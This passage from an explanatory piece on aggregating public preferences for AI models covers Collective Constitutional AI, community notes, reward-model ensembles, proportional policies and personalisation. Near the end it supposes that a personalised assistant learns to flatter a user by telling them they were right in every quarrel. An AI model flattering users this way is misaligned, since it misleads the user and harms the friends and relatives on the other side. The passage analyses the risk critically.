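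X began trying a related form of collaboration outside the laboratory in February 2026, when it introduced Collaborative Notes. Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the system then decides whether to write a new version. De and colleagues analysed all 19,146 versions produced by early May, along with 211,850 pieces of human feedback.

The notes generally improved, especially when suggestions challenged the draft's main claim. Factual corrections and extra context were most likely to get into the next version, while subjective judgements about whether a post needed a note rarely did. But Collaborative Notes reached Helpful status less often than notes written entirely by people or entirely by AI, and a major reason was a lack of ratings. They also tended to cover posts that hadn't attracted other notes, so those posts may have been harder or less visible.

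Each revision has to be rated again, which uses up the raters' attention that the system depends on. This limits how far developers can rely on deliberation for routine answers. Deliberation is more practical for choosing rules that will apply to millions of answers.

### Public input on a model's principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried this with Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023 they invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers used the results to write a "public constitution", a list of principles for a model to use when judging its own answers in the training method described earlier.

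They collected the votes with Polis, an online tool that groups participants by how they vote. Polis measures consensus across groups by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement together, which penalises low support in any group more heavily than averaging does. With two groups, note P from the earlier example would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and Q would score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The note approved by 100% of one side and 30% of the other would score 0.30, so Q would now beat it.

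About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It left out statements that divided the groups, including one on prioritising marginalised communities and one on putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The consensus rule therefore produced principles with broad support, but didn't settle one of the main disputes about how an AI system should treat a group.

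The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two performed about equally on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. Their political leanings were also similar. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as disability and physical appearance. This difference is direct evidence that public input can change a trained model, but it doesn't show that the participants would have recognised the model's behaviour as what they had asked for.

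For its collective alignment project in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult prompts and explain their choices. It compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found broad agreement. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed amendments, then adopted some and deferred or rejected others. To find out whether the input changed a model as well as the document, researchers would have to compare the model's answers to the same prompts before and after the revision.

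Neither project gave participants final control. In the Anthropic project, researchers decided which statements to remove as duplicates or irrelevant, how much consensus to require, and how to word the final principles. OpenAI decided which proposals to accept. In Coyne's terms, the participants were closer to sources of evidence than to representatives with authority.

That difference can matter even if a company would have chosen the same principles by itself. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) point out in *Axiomatic Choice* that people care about how a decision is made as well as its outcome, and that rankings of possible outcomes may not capture this. A resident who loses a fair vote on a rule may accept the result, but object if a company imposes the same rule without asking. A company could give public input real authority by committing in advance to adopt the result within stated limits,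 and by letting an independent body choose the participants and questions.

Community Notes goes further in one respect, because volunteers' ratings determine which notes appear. Meta's *Community Notes* similarly says that the community, not the company, decides what people write and rate. But the companies still choose the scoring formula, the threshold and the safeguards, and those choices affect which notes pass.

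Because participants judge rules for everyone, public input could also supply the missing information about effects on others, provided they know about those effects.

### Several reward models

When no compromise on a question is satisfactory, a developer can preserve the disagreement. In 2025 Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira proposed training a set of reward models whose preferences match the split among raters on every pair of responses. If 73% of people prefer the begging notice about the lost cat, about 73% of the reward models should too. The developer can then train a separate policy on each reward model, and either let users choose between the policies or pick one at random.

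This method doesn't require records of which rater made which choice, so it is easier to use with existing data. But like a single reward model, it can't distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who are each torn, so it would represent both as disagreement. A set of reward models can also reproduce disagreements that come from careless ratings, so the developer still needs to check raters' consistency.

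Other methods train a reward model for each known group and try to improve the result for the group served worst. This protects minorities better than averaging does, but it depends on how the developer defines the groups and compares their scores. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that group labels are often unavailable and propose a method that uses only ordinary comparisons.

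### Policies in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues want a policy to give each response roughly as often as people rank it first. The difficulty is that pairwise comparisons don't directly reveal how many people have each favourite. They do set an upper limit. If a response wins only 45% of its comparisons with some rival, no more than 45% of people can rank it first, because everyone who did would choose it over that rival. The method finds each response's lowest win rate against any rival and sets:

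probability of a response = its lowest win rate / sum of all the lowest win rates

In the high-street example, response A, which recommends closing the street to cars, wins 55% of its comparisons with each of B and C. B, which sets out both sides, wins 45% against A and 100% against C, the clumsy paraphrase. The lowest win rates are therefore 55% for A, 45% for B and 0% for C, so the policy writes A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time. These proportions exactly match the raters' first choices. Reward learning with strong optimisation would almost always write B, and a maximal lottery would always write A.

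The match isn't always exact. In the earlier example, half the raters rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair is tied, so the method gives each response a third, even though Y is nobody's favourite. X and Z should each get half, so they receive only two-thirds of their proper share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of the proper share for every possible population, where M is the number of responses. This limit is two-thirds with three responses, as in the example, and 10% with 20, though a method may do much better on real data.

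The approach also limits how much raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. A group that makes up 20% of the raters can't raise its favourite above 60%, whatever ratings it gives. Under ordinary reward learning, a small change in the votes can switch a strongly optimised policy from one response to another.

Proportional representation sometimes means giving an answer that most people like less. No method can guarantee proportional shares and also always choose the response that beats every other by majority. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts the policy gradually from the first goal to the second.

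They tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the films recommended by reward learning and Nash learning to a random film about 78% and 77% of the time, respectively, but neither method ever recommended some groups' favourites. People preferred the most proportional version's recommendations to a random film only 60% of the time, but it gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its proper share of recommendations.

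A test with a small language model and invented preferences about colours showed a similar trade-off. The differences were smaller on more realistic prompts, with GPT-4.1 standing in for human raters. On prompts that compared writing styles, the proportional version won almost as often as DPO (84% to 85%) and served the least represented group better (50% of its proper share to DPO's 38%). People haven't yet judged these models, so we don't know whether they would notice or value the difference.

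Proportional answers suit recommendations, creative writing and some questions of opinion, but they are a poor choice for facts. If 20% of raters believe in the wrong dose of a medicine, a proportional chatbot will recommend that dose one time in five, which benefits nobody. Proportional answers also don't help when everyone prefers something that harms the group. If all residents choose notices in capitals for themselves, a proportional policy will write every notice in capitals.

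### Personalisation and its side effects

Personalisation goes further by giving each user responses that suit them. Two people who want different levels of detail in an answer about the water supply no longer have to accept a compromise. Arrow's theorem is not an obstacle, because the developer doesn't need a single ranking for the group. The small gain in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests that the benefit may be modest at present.

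But even when a method learns each user's preferences separately, one user's choice can still affect the others. Suppose 60 of 100 residents prefer plain notices and would each lose 0.5 by receiving one in capitals, while the other 40 would each gain 1. As before, each notice in capitals also makes every other resident worse off by 0.02. A shared policy that follows the majority writes only plain notices, while a personalised one writes 40 in capitals.

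| Policy | Result for the 40 who like capitals | Result for the 60 who like plain notices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, following the majority | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personalised | 0.22 | −0.80 | −0.39 |

Personalisation gives everyone the notice they prefer but lowers average welfare. The 40 end up slightly better off, but this makes the others worse off. The shared policy had prevented this harm because it was not based on what the minority wanted.

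The result depends on what the majority likes. If 60 residents preferred capitals and 40 preferred plain notices, a shared policy would write capitals for all 100 and the average would be −1.58. Personalisation would write capitals for only 60 and raise the average to −0.59, which is still worse than plain notices for everyone. Neither policy accounts for the harm to neighbours, so any reduction in that harm is accidental.

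The same problem arises with advice. If a personalised model learns that a user likes to be told they were right in every quarrel, it may satisfy that user better than a shared model would. The user's friends and relatives don't contribute to the personalised score, and they may receive fewer apologies. If their assistants also learn to take their side, each person may become more confident that they're right, and the quarrel may become harder to resolve.

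A developer could limit these effects by personalising only some features of an answer. Residents might vote to reserve capitals for emergencies but let each user choose the length and tone of a notice. The developer would have to measure which features affect other people, because users' satisfaction with their own notices wouldn't show it. Long notices, for example, affect everyone who has to scroll past them to find the one about the water, even though length may seem like a private choice.
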